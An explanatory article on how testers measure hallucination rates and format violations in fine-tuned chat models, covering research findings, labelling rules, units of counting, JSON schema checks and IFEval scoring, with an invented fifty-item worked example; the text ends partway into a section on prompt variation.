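# Measuring hallucination rate and format violations in fine-tuned chat models

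## What is measured when a fine-tuned chat model is tested

A chat model is a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, which its makers have trained to answer users' messages. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on chosen examples so that it answers in a particular way, such as in a company's tone or in a layout that other software can read. Developers often report two numbers for a fine-tuned model. The hallucination rate is how often the model states something false, or something unsupported by the source it is checked against. The format violation rate is how often a reply breaks a stated requirement on its form, such as a word limit. To get either number, a tester asks the model questions, labels the replies and divides one count by another, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

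### Why form and truth can come apart

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the method as giving a model prompts with examples of correct responses, which are often written by people. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token (a word or part of a word) in those responses a little more probable. OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning service, but developers can still apply the method to any model whose weights they can download. The guide lists producing content in a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions among the uses that suit the method best, but it does not list teaching the model new facts.

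Fine-tuning treats the opening bracket of a target response and a date in the middle of it the same way, as tokens to reproduce. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that an example containing facts therefore both teaches the model how to answer and requires it to produce particular claims. If the model did not properly learn those claims in its earlier training, fine-tuning rewards it for a reply that looks right, whether or not it had any basis for that reply.

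Models learn a format much faster than they learn new facts. Gekhman and colleagues reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that models learn examples with new facts slowly, and that hallucination rises linearly as they learn them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and separated its stages. They asked a model a large set of factual questions, each many times, and kept the questions it always got right ("known") and those it never got right ("unknown"). Then they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 of each kind. The model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy on known facts absent from the training data peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.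 When the researchers trained on known facts alone, it held steady. A developer who checked only the format would have seen the model succeed early and missed the later drop in accuracy.

Why this happens is less settled. One behavioural account is that every training example rewards an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. Becker and colleagues have evidence that fits this account. They kept the number of training examples and refusals fixed, varied only the share of known claims in the targets, and then asked for biographies of 500 people. With known claims only, the model declined 214 times, and evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it did write. With half the claims unknown, it declined 13 times and the supported share was 39.5%. Kaplan and colleagues favour interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar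 way. They taught a model facts about made-up places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and some with random identifiers. At a million made-up facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by 0 to 4 points with the identifiers. If the model had only learned to guess, accuracy should have fallen equally in both cases. Both accounts can be right, since Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model still recalls what it used to recall, while Becker and colleagues tested, in large part, whether it declines to answer about people it knows little about.

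Fine-tuning can greatly increase hallucination. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained a Mistral model on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, chosen for their professional style and terminology, and had it summarise 240 financial texts. The original model invented a sum of money in 5.4% of its summaries. The fine-tuned model did so in 82.5%, often inserting the same figure into summaries of unrelated documents. Adding financial questions and arithmetic training raised the rate further (to 90.8% in the paper's results, 98% in its abstract). This is an extreme case. The summaries also sounded more professional than the original model's, so a reader judging by style would have preferred them.

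Fine-tuning does not have to lower truthfulness. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning brought a model to 83.5% on its target task but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 13.9 points. An altered training method reached 83.3% with a drop of 2.6 points. Fine-tuning can also reduce hallucination. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), training on dialogues that cite their source passages cut one Mistral model's hallucination rate from 0.078 to 0.010. A smaller model in the same work also stopped hallucinating, but it did so by avoiding specific claims.

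Even without any training, a model's replies can become better formatted but less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small language models with constrained decoding, in which software stops the model from writing anything that would break a required layout. The share of replies with a valid layout rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Well-formed wrong answers rose from 49.5% of replies to 88.9%. A tester who reported only the share of valid layouts would have missed the drop in correct answers.

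### The steps of an evaluation

Testing begins with choosing test items. A test item is one prompt plus whatever a tester needs to score the reply, such as a reference answer or a source document. The items must be new to the model, which is why OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises developers to split their examples into a training portion and a test portion. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, likewise advises testers to tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another, and lists failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

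Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which a small test can detect. The advice concerns agents, models that act through tools over many steps, but teams testing chat models face the same trade-off. Test items drawn from failures are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often faults occur in ordinary use, because they over-represent hard cases. Anthropic also advises checking that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a reply to each item. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that experts should also help write the questions. After building a set of 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis,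 they concluded that hallucination figures lack validity when experts join only at the end.

Next the tester collects replies. A reply is the full text the model returns for one test item. The same model can give different replies to the same prompt. NAAIMES notes that some variation persists even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make the model always pick its most probable next token. So the tester has to decide how many replies to collect per item, and has to record the settings and the exact model version.

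Each reply then needs a label that assigns it to a class. An ordinary program can often label format by whether it can read the reply. Truth is harder to label. Norman and colleagues observe that the field has no settled operational definition of hallucination, and their own relies on the judgement of a human expert competent to assess the statement. Labels from one or more people serve as the standard, but people are slow and expensive, so testers often use a judge, a second language model that works from written criteria. According to NAAIMES, testers should validate the judge's labels against human ones on a representative sample, because the judge also makes errors.

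The tester must also decide whether a reply gets one label or several. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) gives each reply to a mathematical problem two scores. The first is for whether the answer is right, recovering it from badly formed text where possible, and the second is for whether the output is valid and complete. A reply succeeds only if it passes both tests. Abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, need their own label too, or they get counted as something else. One model that Becker and colleagues trained scored 3.2 points below its ordinary counterpart on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The whole gap came from 30 prompts, out of 541, that the model had refused.

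Calculating a hallucination rate requires a unit, which can be a whole reply or a single statement within it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of answers drawn from supplied documents, found at least one hallucination in 12 of 40 replies, a rate of 30%. Replies from Google's Gemini that contained any hallucination contained four on average. The rate per statement would have been different for the same replies. The tester also has to say which replies belong in the denominator, a choice that can change the result considerably.

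The last step is to run the whole procedure on the model as it was before fine-tuning. A hallucination rate of 12% after fine-tuning means little alone, since the rate may have been 3% or 30% before. The earlier version is a better baseline than another company's model, which will differ in its training data and in many other ways. NAAIMES requires the same scoring criteria and the same graders for every model in a comparison. If a tester changes the grader between the two runs, that change alone may cause a difference in the rates.

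All of this yields a rate on a sample of questions, but the tester usually wants to know how the model will perform beyond that sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure while it remains uncertain whether they differ on the second. The same distinction applies to error rates. A company about to release a chat model wants the error rate over all the questions its customers will ask. A test of fifty questions is informative about that rate only to the extent that the fifty resemble the rest, and only to within a sampling error.

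### An invented example with fifty test items

Suppose that a company wants a chat model to answer customers' questions from product documents, which it supplies along with each question. The company, the model and all the figures that follow are invented. The model must return its reply as a JSON object with two parts, an answer and a source. JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation, is a text format for structured data, for which Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, sets out a small number of formatting rules. It pairs each value with a name, so that a program can find the value it needs. A good reply to a question about a warranty might be:

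`{"answer": "The warranty lasts two years.", "source": "Product manual, page 14"}`

The company fine-tunes the model on examples of such replies. It tests the model on the same fifty items before and after fine-tuning, collects one reply per item each time, and puts each reply in exactly one class. A reply that breaks the required form, even if only by adding a friendly sentence before the opening bracket, counts as a format violation regardless of what it says about the warranty. The remaining replies count as hallucinated if they state something the documents do not support, such as a three-year warranty. They count as abstentions if they decline to answer, and otherwise as correct.

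| Class of reply | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Format violation | 14 | 4 |
| Hallucinated | 3 | 6 |
| Abstention | 2 | 5 |
| Correct | 31 | 35 |
| All replies | 50 | 50 |

Across all fifty replies, the rate of format violations fell from 28% to 8%, while the hallucination rate rose from 6% to 12%. The company could accurately announce either that correct replies rose from 31 to 35 or that hallucinations doubled.

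The doubling in false answers may not mean that the model became less truthful. The increase is only three replies and might not recur with another fifty questions. Before fine-tuning, 14 replies were classed as format violations and nobody checked their content, so some may also have contained false answers. After fine-tuning, only 4 replies went unchecked. Part of the rise could therefore be errors that the model was already making but that went uncounted because of the format violations.

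The evidence that format improved looks stronger, because there were ten fewer violations and a program detected them. The company would still want to know how much smaller the drop might be on new questions, and whether the outputs the program flags are the ones the company's own software can't read.

The count of six hallucinated replies also depends on who or what labelled them. If a judge assigned the labels, three mistakes would be enough to produce the whole apparent rise, or to make a rise twice as large look like this one.

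## What counts as a hallucination and how a reply gets its label

In the invented test, the company marked a reply as hallucinated when the reply stated something the product documents did not support. Other testers may compare a reply with a document supplied in the prompt, the model's training data, or facts about the world. The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these standards but not another.

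### What a reply is compared with

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, extrinsic hallucinations and factual errors. An intrinsic hallucination is a statement that contradicts the input (the prompt and any document in it) or has no support there. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input can neither confirm nor refute it. A factual error is a statement that is wrong about the world. *HalluLens* does not treat factual errors as a type of hallucination, although one sentence can be both.

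Bang and colleagues use the Olympics to illustrate the difference between a factual error and a hallucination. In December 2024, a user asks about the latest Summer Games, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This is a factual error, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the model's training data. In another example, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be factually correct but an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

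If the prompt for the Tokyo reply had also contained a news report on the closing ceremony in Paris, the reply would still be false about the world and consistent with the training data, but it would also contradict the prompt, which would make it an intrinsic hallucination. If the prompt had instead contained a news report from 2022, the reply would have been consistent with both the prompt and the training data, and false only about the world.

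Not everyone uses these definitions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the terms changed. One widely used scheme divides hallucinations into failures of factuality (correctness about the world) and failures of faithfulness (adherence to the context). The Tokyo reply is a hallucination in that scheme. Two testers using different definitions could therefore correctly report different rates for identical replies.

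The training-data standard is the hardest to apply, since few testers can search what a model learned from. Bang and colleagues write their questions from Wikipedia pages and assume that most leading models trained on Wikipedia. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, accept the definition but point out that a model may have learned something different from another source, so a reply that conflicts with a Wikipedia article need not conflict with the training data. They also question the document standard, because a model that adds a fact from memory may only have failed to follow an instruction to use the document. That distinction matters to a researcher who wants to isolate one ability, but a company that has told its model to answer from the product documents wants to catch the failure whatever its cause.

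Fan and colleagues do not count ordinary mistakes as hallucinations. They exclude reasoning errors, such as a wrong sum, and retrieval errors, where the search system returns an irrelevant document. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, draw a similar line for code by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it relies on. By this test, a loop that stops one step too early is an error, while an instruction to load a software package that does not exist is a hallucination, because no debugging will make the package exist.

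Testers also disagree about hedged statements. Norman and colleagues restrict hallucination to statements presented without qualifying language, so "this could be a sign of arthritis" would not count. Dasu and colleagues are stricter. They gave 17 models impossible coding requests, such as using an invented package, and counted a hallucination even when a model warned that the package might not exist before writing the code. These replies made up 19% of the hallucinations they found. Not counting them as hallucinations would have lowered the overall rate on these requests from 54% to about 44%.

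### The unit of counting

A claim is a single statement that someone could check by itself. A reply usually contains several claims. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and a conversation is a series of turns. Testers calculate hallucination rates over all of these units, and the rate usually rises with the size of the unit, because one false claim is enough for the whole reply and the conversation containing it to be labeled as hallucinated.

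If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, the probability that all the claims in a 20-claim reply are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The other 33% of such replies contain at least one false claim. In general, if a share *p* of claims is false and a reply has *n* claims, the share of replies with an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 2% error rate, about 10% of 5-claim replies and 64% of 50-claim replies contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster in the same replies, which lowers these figures somewhat.

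Fine-tuning can change how much a model writes, so the hallucination rate per reply can rise while the rate per claim falls. In the invented test, 34 replies were labelled either hallucinated or correct before fine-tuning, and 3 of them were hallucinated. Afterwards, 6 of 41 were hallucinated, so the rate per reply rose from 8.8% to 14.6%. Suppose each of these replies made two claims before fine-tuning and four afterwards, and each hallucinated reply contained exactly one unsupported claim. The rate per claim would then fall from 3 in 68 (4.4%) to 6 in 164 (3.7%).

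Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect with their benchmark *HalluDial*, though on models that are now old. They gave each model a passage of knowledge and the conversation so far, asked for the next reply, and labelled it with a model trained for the purpose. They counted a dialogue as hallucinated if any turn in it was. Llama-2-7B-chat hallucinated in 10.87% of turns and 36.96% of dialogues, and GPT-4o in 2.77% and 11.70%. The benchmark's dialogues average 4.48 turns, so if errors were independent, the formula above would predict about 40% of dialogues for the Llama model, a little more than the measured rate. The rates are rough, because the labelling model's labels differed from the benchmark's own on about 14% of test replies.

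Developers sometimes publish error rates in two units. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's documentation, reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, made incorrect claims about 0.8% of the time, while 5.8% of its replies had at least one major error. The model could look more or less accurate depending on which figure someone cites.

The reply is the natural unit when a customer will act on the answer, since one wrong claim about a warranty can be enough to harm them. Counting claims gives more detail, because it distinguishes a reply with one error from a reply that is invented throughout. But a rate per claim is easier to lower artificially, because a model can pad its replies with safe facts or say very little. Bang and colleagues guard against short replies by also scoring how many supported claims a reply contains, up to a target of 32. Fan and colleagues draw five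 claims at random from each reply, so that a long reply counts no more than a short one.

### Matching quotations and reference answers

The easiest way to label a reply is to have the model quote its source and have a program search the source for the quotation. Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) did this with 14 models in *SEER*. They asked each model to pick out the phrases in a text that express emotion, and counted a phrase as hallucinated if it did not appear in the text exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization. On single sentences, the worst model, Phi-4-mini, invented or altered 16.3% of its phrases. When the models had to copy out the whole text and mark the phrases in place, no model tested exceeded 5%.

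A program like this needs no judge and gives the same label every time, but it checks only whether the quoted words appear in the passage. In passages of five sentences, models marked emotional phrases in up to half of the neutral sentences. Those answers were wrong, but they didn't add to the hallucination rate because the models had copied the phrases exactly. The program also labels a reply a hallucination if the model changes "a" to "the" in an otherwise accurate quotation. The company could use this method if it required a quoted sentence in the source field of each reply. If the field held only a page number, a program could confirm that the manual has a page 14 but not that the warranty is on it.

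Many tests compare the reply with a reference answer prepared in advance. For the short questions in *HalluLens*, a language model writes a question from a section of a Wikipedia page (for example, who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951) and then, in a separate step, takes the answer from the same section. The tested model replies without seeing the page. A judge first decides whether the model declined to answer. If it did not, the judge labels the answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinated, because Wikipedia contains the answer. GPT-4o hallucinated on 45% of the questions it attempted.

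Such labels depend on accurate reference answers. When Bang and colleagues inspected a subset, 2.8% of the answers were wrong, so a model that got every question right would still appear to hallucinate on nearly 3% of them. These errors matter more as models improve. Fan and colleagues note that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA, a well-known test of short factual questions, are thought to be faulty, and that GPT-5 with web search already scored 95.1%. Faulty items could therefore account for more than half of its remaining errors. A reference answer also covers only one fact. If a reply names the right general but adds a false reason for MacArthur's dismissal, a judge that compares only the name will pass it.

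Testers don't need a correct answer for comparison if they ask about something that does not exist. Bang and colleagues made up names of animals, medicines and businesses, checked them against databases or a search engine, and counted a hallucination whenever a reply treated one as real. GPT-4o did so 42% of the time on average. Dasu and colleagues attached a note to each of their 270 impossible requests explaining why nobody could fulfil it, so the judge could check the reply against that explanation. The labels are unusually clear, but the rates describe a model's behaviour on trick questions, and few customers ask about products that don't exist.

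### Checking claims against a supplied document

When the prompt contains a document, a labeller can check whether the document supports each statement in the reply. In technical terms, a text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a single verdict on the whole reply works poorly because the correct sentences around an isolated error hide it. In the paper's method, one model extracts the claims and another step compares each claim with the source. The extracting model has to copy claims word for word, because if it rephrased them it might correct a mistake before anyone checked it.

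Labels can be finer than supported or unsupported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Only the first counts in the model's favour. Separating unverifiable from non-factual is useful to a developer because a model that adds to its documents has a different fault from one that contradicts them. The judge that prepared the labels for *HalluDial* also had to identify the faulty part of a reply and explain the error, which makes the label easier for a person to review.

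This method can't detect errors in the document. If the manual is out of date, a faithful reply is false but still gets a clean label. If the search system supplies the manual for the wrong product, the model may repeat it accurately and mislead the customer. The label also depends on how much the labeller infers. Suppose a manual lists every country where the warranty applies, and Norway is not on the list. It follows that the warranty does not apply in Norway, but a strict labeller would mark a reply saying so as a hallucination because the manual has no sentence about Norway.

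### Splitting a reply and searching for evidence

If there is no document and no reference answer, the tester has to find evidence for whatever the model wrote. Testers usually split the reply into claims and search for each one.

Splitting a reply into claims also requires rules. The instructions in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tell a model to divide sentences that join different facts, to replace "he" or "it" with the name where the reply gives one, and to extract claims exactly as written even if they look false. "The warranty lasts two years and covers parts and labour" then becomes three claims. If only the length of the warranty is wrong, the error rate is one in three. A tester who left the sentence whole would record an error rate of 100%.

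Splitting a sentence too finely can change its meaning. "The battery lasts ten hours with the screen dimmed" may be true when "the battery lasts ten hours" is false. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) therefore forbids splitting a sentence where that would change its meaning or separate a clause from its subject. *TriQua* (2026) proposes keeping the basic fact (the battery, its life, ten hours) and attaching conditions such as the dimmed screen as separate qualifiers, so that the checker receives them together.

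Current models are good at splitting replies into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 replies. One claim misstated the reply, and 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. Deciding whether a claim is true is harder. For the long answers in *HalluLens*, a model split each reply, retrieved passages from Wikipedia and judged every claim against them. Its final verdicts matched human ones in 76.8% of cases. The systems and tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most errors occur after the splitting.

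Many testers have used SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) for the search. It writes a query for each claim, sends it to Google, repeats this up to five times and then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues observed that it uses only the short extracts on the results page. It can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table deep inside a paper, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. In one of their examples, SAFE rejected a correct statement about a physics review because none of the extracts showed the relevant passage.

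*HALLUHARD* shows how many decisions go into a single hallucination rate. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than a thousand citations and half have between 5 and 30, so that some questions concern facts likely to be rare in training data. After each of the first two replies, a second language model plays the user by reading the conversation and writing a follow-up question, for three turns in total. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources beside the claims they support.

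The labelling of a legal, research or medical reply runs as follows:

1. A model extracts the claims that have a citation attached, skipping expressions of uncertainty.
2. The judge searches for the cited source, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the full text of the most promising results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF, and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages.
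4. It decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether the source supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as hallucinated.

A claim that is only partly supported by its source counts as unsupported. One model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. But SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed at the last step. Searching only for the paper's title would not have caught the error.

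To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of these three subjects and sampled five claims per reply, for at most 1,500 claims per model in each subject. They labelled each programming reply as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same reply. They counted a programming reply as hallucinated if it contained even one nonexistent package, function or installation command.

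Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. Newer models have since replaced both. These averages combine per-claim rates in three subjects with a per-reply rate in programming. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, including the programming rate of 15.8% lowers the average from 45.7% to 38.2%. Including programming makes little difference for Opus 4.5 with search, because all four of its rates are close to 30%.

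The separate verdicts on source and content are more informative than the average. On the research questions, web search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A tester who checked only whether the references were real would therefore have reported a rate of about 6% with search, even though the cited sources did not support about half the claims.

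In law, medicine and research, rates also rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 4% to 20% of the false references in a first reply came up again later. In *HalluDial*, by contrast, most models did slightly better when the conversation contained their own earlier replies instead of correct ones written for them. But those models received fresh knowledge at every turn, which may have kept an early mistake from spreading. In programming, the *HALLUHARD* rates fell over the conversation, as broad requests narrowed to small repairs.

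People checked some of the labels. Two postgraduates independently extracted and labelled more than 120 claims from ten research replies, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of verdicts about references and 87.9% of verdicts about content. The postgraduates had initially agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. For law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. Reviewing existing verdicts is an easier test for the judge to pass than comparison with labels made from scratch. Fan and colleagues describe no human check of the labels for the medical or programming questions.

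Most disagreements about content were over strictness. One annotator wanted a claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The judge rejected a claim about teaching because the cited book did not contain the claim's illustrative sample questions, though another automated judge accepted them as a fair application of the book. The first judge also rejected a reference because its page range ended at 644 instead of 645. The labellers had no rule for how close a match has to be, so a better search engine would not settle any of these cases.

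The method can also miss false statements. It doesn't count those without a citation, so a model that cites less has less of its writing checked. If a website blocks the judge, the claim citing it passes by default.

### Domain experts and what they cost

People have to decide what a good answer looks like before they can label a bad one, as Norman and colleagues learned from the medical half of their test. The team wrote the medical questions from public sources, and a physician and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered them. An automated program then scored both sets of answers on 12 measures, including how many factual claims an answer made and how often it referred to evidence.

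The physician scored considerably worse than the model on the combined hallucination measure. His answers made many claims, listed several possible diagnoses and cited nothing. When the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, he said "med school". Doctors do not give references to patients, and they name possibilities that later tests will rule out, but the scoring penalised both habits. Four of the measures were zero for every answer from both the physician and the model, because they were based on features such as disclaimers that a text is fictional.

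This experience is why they call for involving experts from the start. The evidence is thin, with one physician and a small set of questions, and a critic could blame the choice of measures more than the absence of a doctor. But a doctor who had seen the measures beforehand would probably have objected to them, and that is most of their argument for involving experts early.

Norman and colleagues put the price of expert advice in medicine, law or science at several hundred dollars an hour, and concede that experts in one field are of little use in another. At $300 an hour, the ten hours that the *HALLUHARD* annotators spent on ten replies would cost $3,000. Norman and colleagues argue that expert advice costs little compared with training a model, and that expert answers stay useful until the law or the science changes, while models go out of date quickly. This argument applies better to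 a large laboratory than to a small company adapting someone else's model. For product questions, though, the experts are the company's own support staff. They know which mistakes lead to complaints, and an afternoon of their time before the test may prevent many disputed labels.

### A written rule for the product documents

The company in the invented example could give its human or automated labellers the following rule for checking each reply as a whole against the documents supplied with its question.

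1. Check the form first. If the reply breaks the required format, label it a format violation and stop.
2. Compare every claim in the answer with the documents for that question, and with nothing else. Greetings and repetitions of the customer's own words are not claims.
3. A claim has support if a document contains it in any wording, or if it follows from the document by simple arithmetic or logic. A claim that is merely likely has no support, and neither does a wrong sum.
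4. One unsupported claim makes the whole reply hallucinated, however much of the rest is right.
5. A true claim that is absent from the documents also makes the reply hallucinated. Add the tag "true but absent".
6. Words such as "probably", or a warning that the model is unsure, do not excuse an unsupported claim.
7. The source entry is a claim as well. If the page it names does not support the answer, the reply is hallucinated.
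8. A reply that declines to answer and makes no claim about the product is an abstention, even if the answer was in the documents.
9. Label everything else correct.

Suppose that page 14 of the manual gives a two-year warranty covering parts, and that the documents contain nothing about repair times or telephone support. With valid JSON and the right page in the source entry wherever one exists, the rule sorts some awkward answers like this:

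| Answer in the reply | Label | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| "A product bought in March 2026 has cover until March 2028." | Correct | Follows by addition |
| "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage." | Hallucinated | The second half has no support |
| "The warranty lasts two years. You can also phone us on weekdays." | Hallucinated, true but absent | The phone line exists, but not in the documents |
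| "I can't find repair times, but they are usually about a week." | Hallucinated | A guess after a warning |
| "I can't find repair times in the manual." | Abstention | No claim about the product |

The company may find the third label harsh, since the customer got correct and useful information. The reply gets that label because nothing the model was given supported its mention of the phone line, and a model that adds unsupported details will at some point give a wrong opening time. A company that cares only about false information could change the rule, as long as it does so before anyone labels a reply and uses the same rule for both models.

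The tag makes it possible to see the effect of that choice. Suppose that two of the six hallucinated replies after fine-tuning are true but absent from the documents, that none of the three from before are, and that the documents contain no errors. These details, like the rest of the example, are invented. Hallucinated replies then rise from three to six when checked against the documents, but only from three to four when checked against real-world facts.

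## What counts as a format violation and how programs check for it

The first step in the company's labelling rule is to check a reply's form. A program can test almost instantly whether a reply is valid JSON, and it gives the same result every time. But someone has to decide what the program should accept, and that choice can change the violation rate as much as fine-tuning does.

### Where a reply can fail

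A schema is a machine-readable description of the data a program requires. It specifies the names an object must contain, how they nest, and the type of value that belongs to each. The company's schema requires an answer and a source, both text. Suppose, for illustration, that it also limits the answer to ten words. A reply can then fail at four layers.

| Layer | Reply | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `{"answer": "The warranty lasts two years.", "source": "Product manual, page 14"` | The closing bracket is missing, so the software can't read the object |
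| Schema | `{"answer": "The warranty lasts two years."}` | Valid JSON, but there is no source |
| Type | `{"answer": "The warranty lasts two years.", "source": 14}` | The source is a number instead of text |
| Stated limit | `{"answer": "The warranty lasts two years from the date on which you bought it.", "source": "Product manual, page 14"}` | The answer has thirteen words |

Parsing has to come first, because a program can't look for a source in text it can't parse. One tool often handles the other three layers together, since JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, can express required names, types and many limits. Recording which layer failed is still useful because the remedies differ. A missing bracket may mean that the reply hit a length limit, and the software can request another reply. One line of code can convert the number 14 to text, but no code can recover a source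 that the model never wrote.

JSON Schema permits extra fields unless the schema forbids them, so a reply with an unrequested `"note"` field might pass at one company and fail at another. A reply that cites page 41 instead of page 14 passes all four layers, but the error is in its content, so the company's rule counts the reply as hallucinated.

### IFEval and its four scores

Programs can also check requirements on ordinary prose, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a Google benchmark that set the pattern for such tests. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone", because readers may disagree on whether a response meets them, and uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can test. These include a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, an exact closing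 phrase and output entirely in JSON.

Each of the 541 prompts adds one to three constraints to a simple task. A language model was used to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and people then checked every prompt by hand. The programs test only the constraints, so if a prompt asks for a 400-word blog post on how to sleep well, a post of that length passes even if its advice is bad.

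Under strict scoring, the program tests the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this rejected some replies most people would accept. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" might put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text would break the match. They added loose scoring, which uses three edits: removing the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (often "Hope it helps."). The program tries all eight combinations of these edits, including no edits, and passes the reply if any version meets the constraint.

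*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a case in which correct JSON follows an opening such as "Sure, here is the answer:". If the opening is on its own line, the reply fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring. A person reading the reply in a chat window would hardly notice the extra line, but a standard JSON parser that receives the whole reply stops with an error at the first letter, so the company's software would have nothing to show the customer.

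Software that first searches for the opening bracket would handle a greeting before the JSON object, but loose scoring doesn't always match that behavior. If the greeting and the object are on the same line, deleting the first line also deletes the object, so the reply fails both strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring can also pass replies that a particular parser would reject. One IFEval prompt lets the model wrap its JSON in markdown code marks (three backticks), which would break a parser that expects the bare object.

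Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring also creates false passes. If the limit is 100 words, a 108-word reply passes once the scorer deletes its ten-word first line.

In the invented test, loose scoring could remove most of the measured improvement. Suppose that 9 of the 14 format violations before fine-tuning, and 1 of the 4 afterwards, were valid objects below a friendly opening line. Strict scoring gives the original rates of 28% and 8%. Loose scoring leaves 5 violations before and 3 after, or 10% and 6%. Most of the improvement under strict scoring would then come from the model learning to leave out the greeting. If the company's parser can't handle greetings, that improvement is real, and strict scoring is the right way to measure it.

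IFEval reports accuracy per instruction, which is the share of all constraints that the model met, and per prompt, which is the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. If a prompt has three constraints and the model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three about 86% of the time (0.95³). Hallucination rates are higher per reply than per claim for the same reason.

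Accuracy can be measured per prompt or per instruction, with strict or loose scoring, which gives four scores. For GPT-4 in 2023, they ranged from 76.9% (strict, per prompt) to 85.4% (loose, per instruction). Papers differ over which to report. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* uses strict accuracy per prompt, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, also gives a reply in the wrong language a score of zero, however many constraints it meets. Strict accuracy per prompt is the closest match for software that needs every part of a reply to be right, though accuracy per instruction is more useful for finding which requirement causes failures.

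### Small changes to the prompt

Scores on IFEval have since come close to the maximum. GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and has had several successors, passed 95.9% of the prompts under strict scoring. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that passes one prompt also passes very similar ones.

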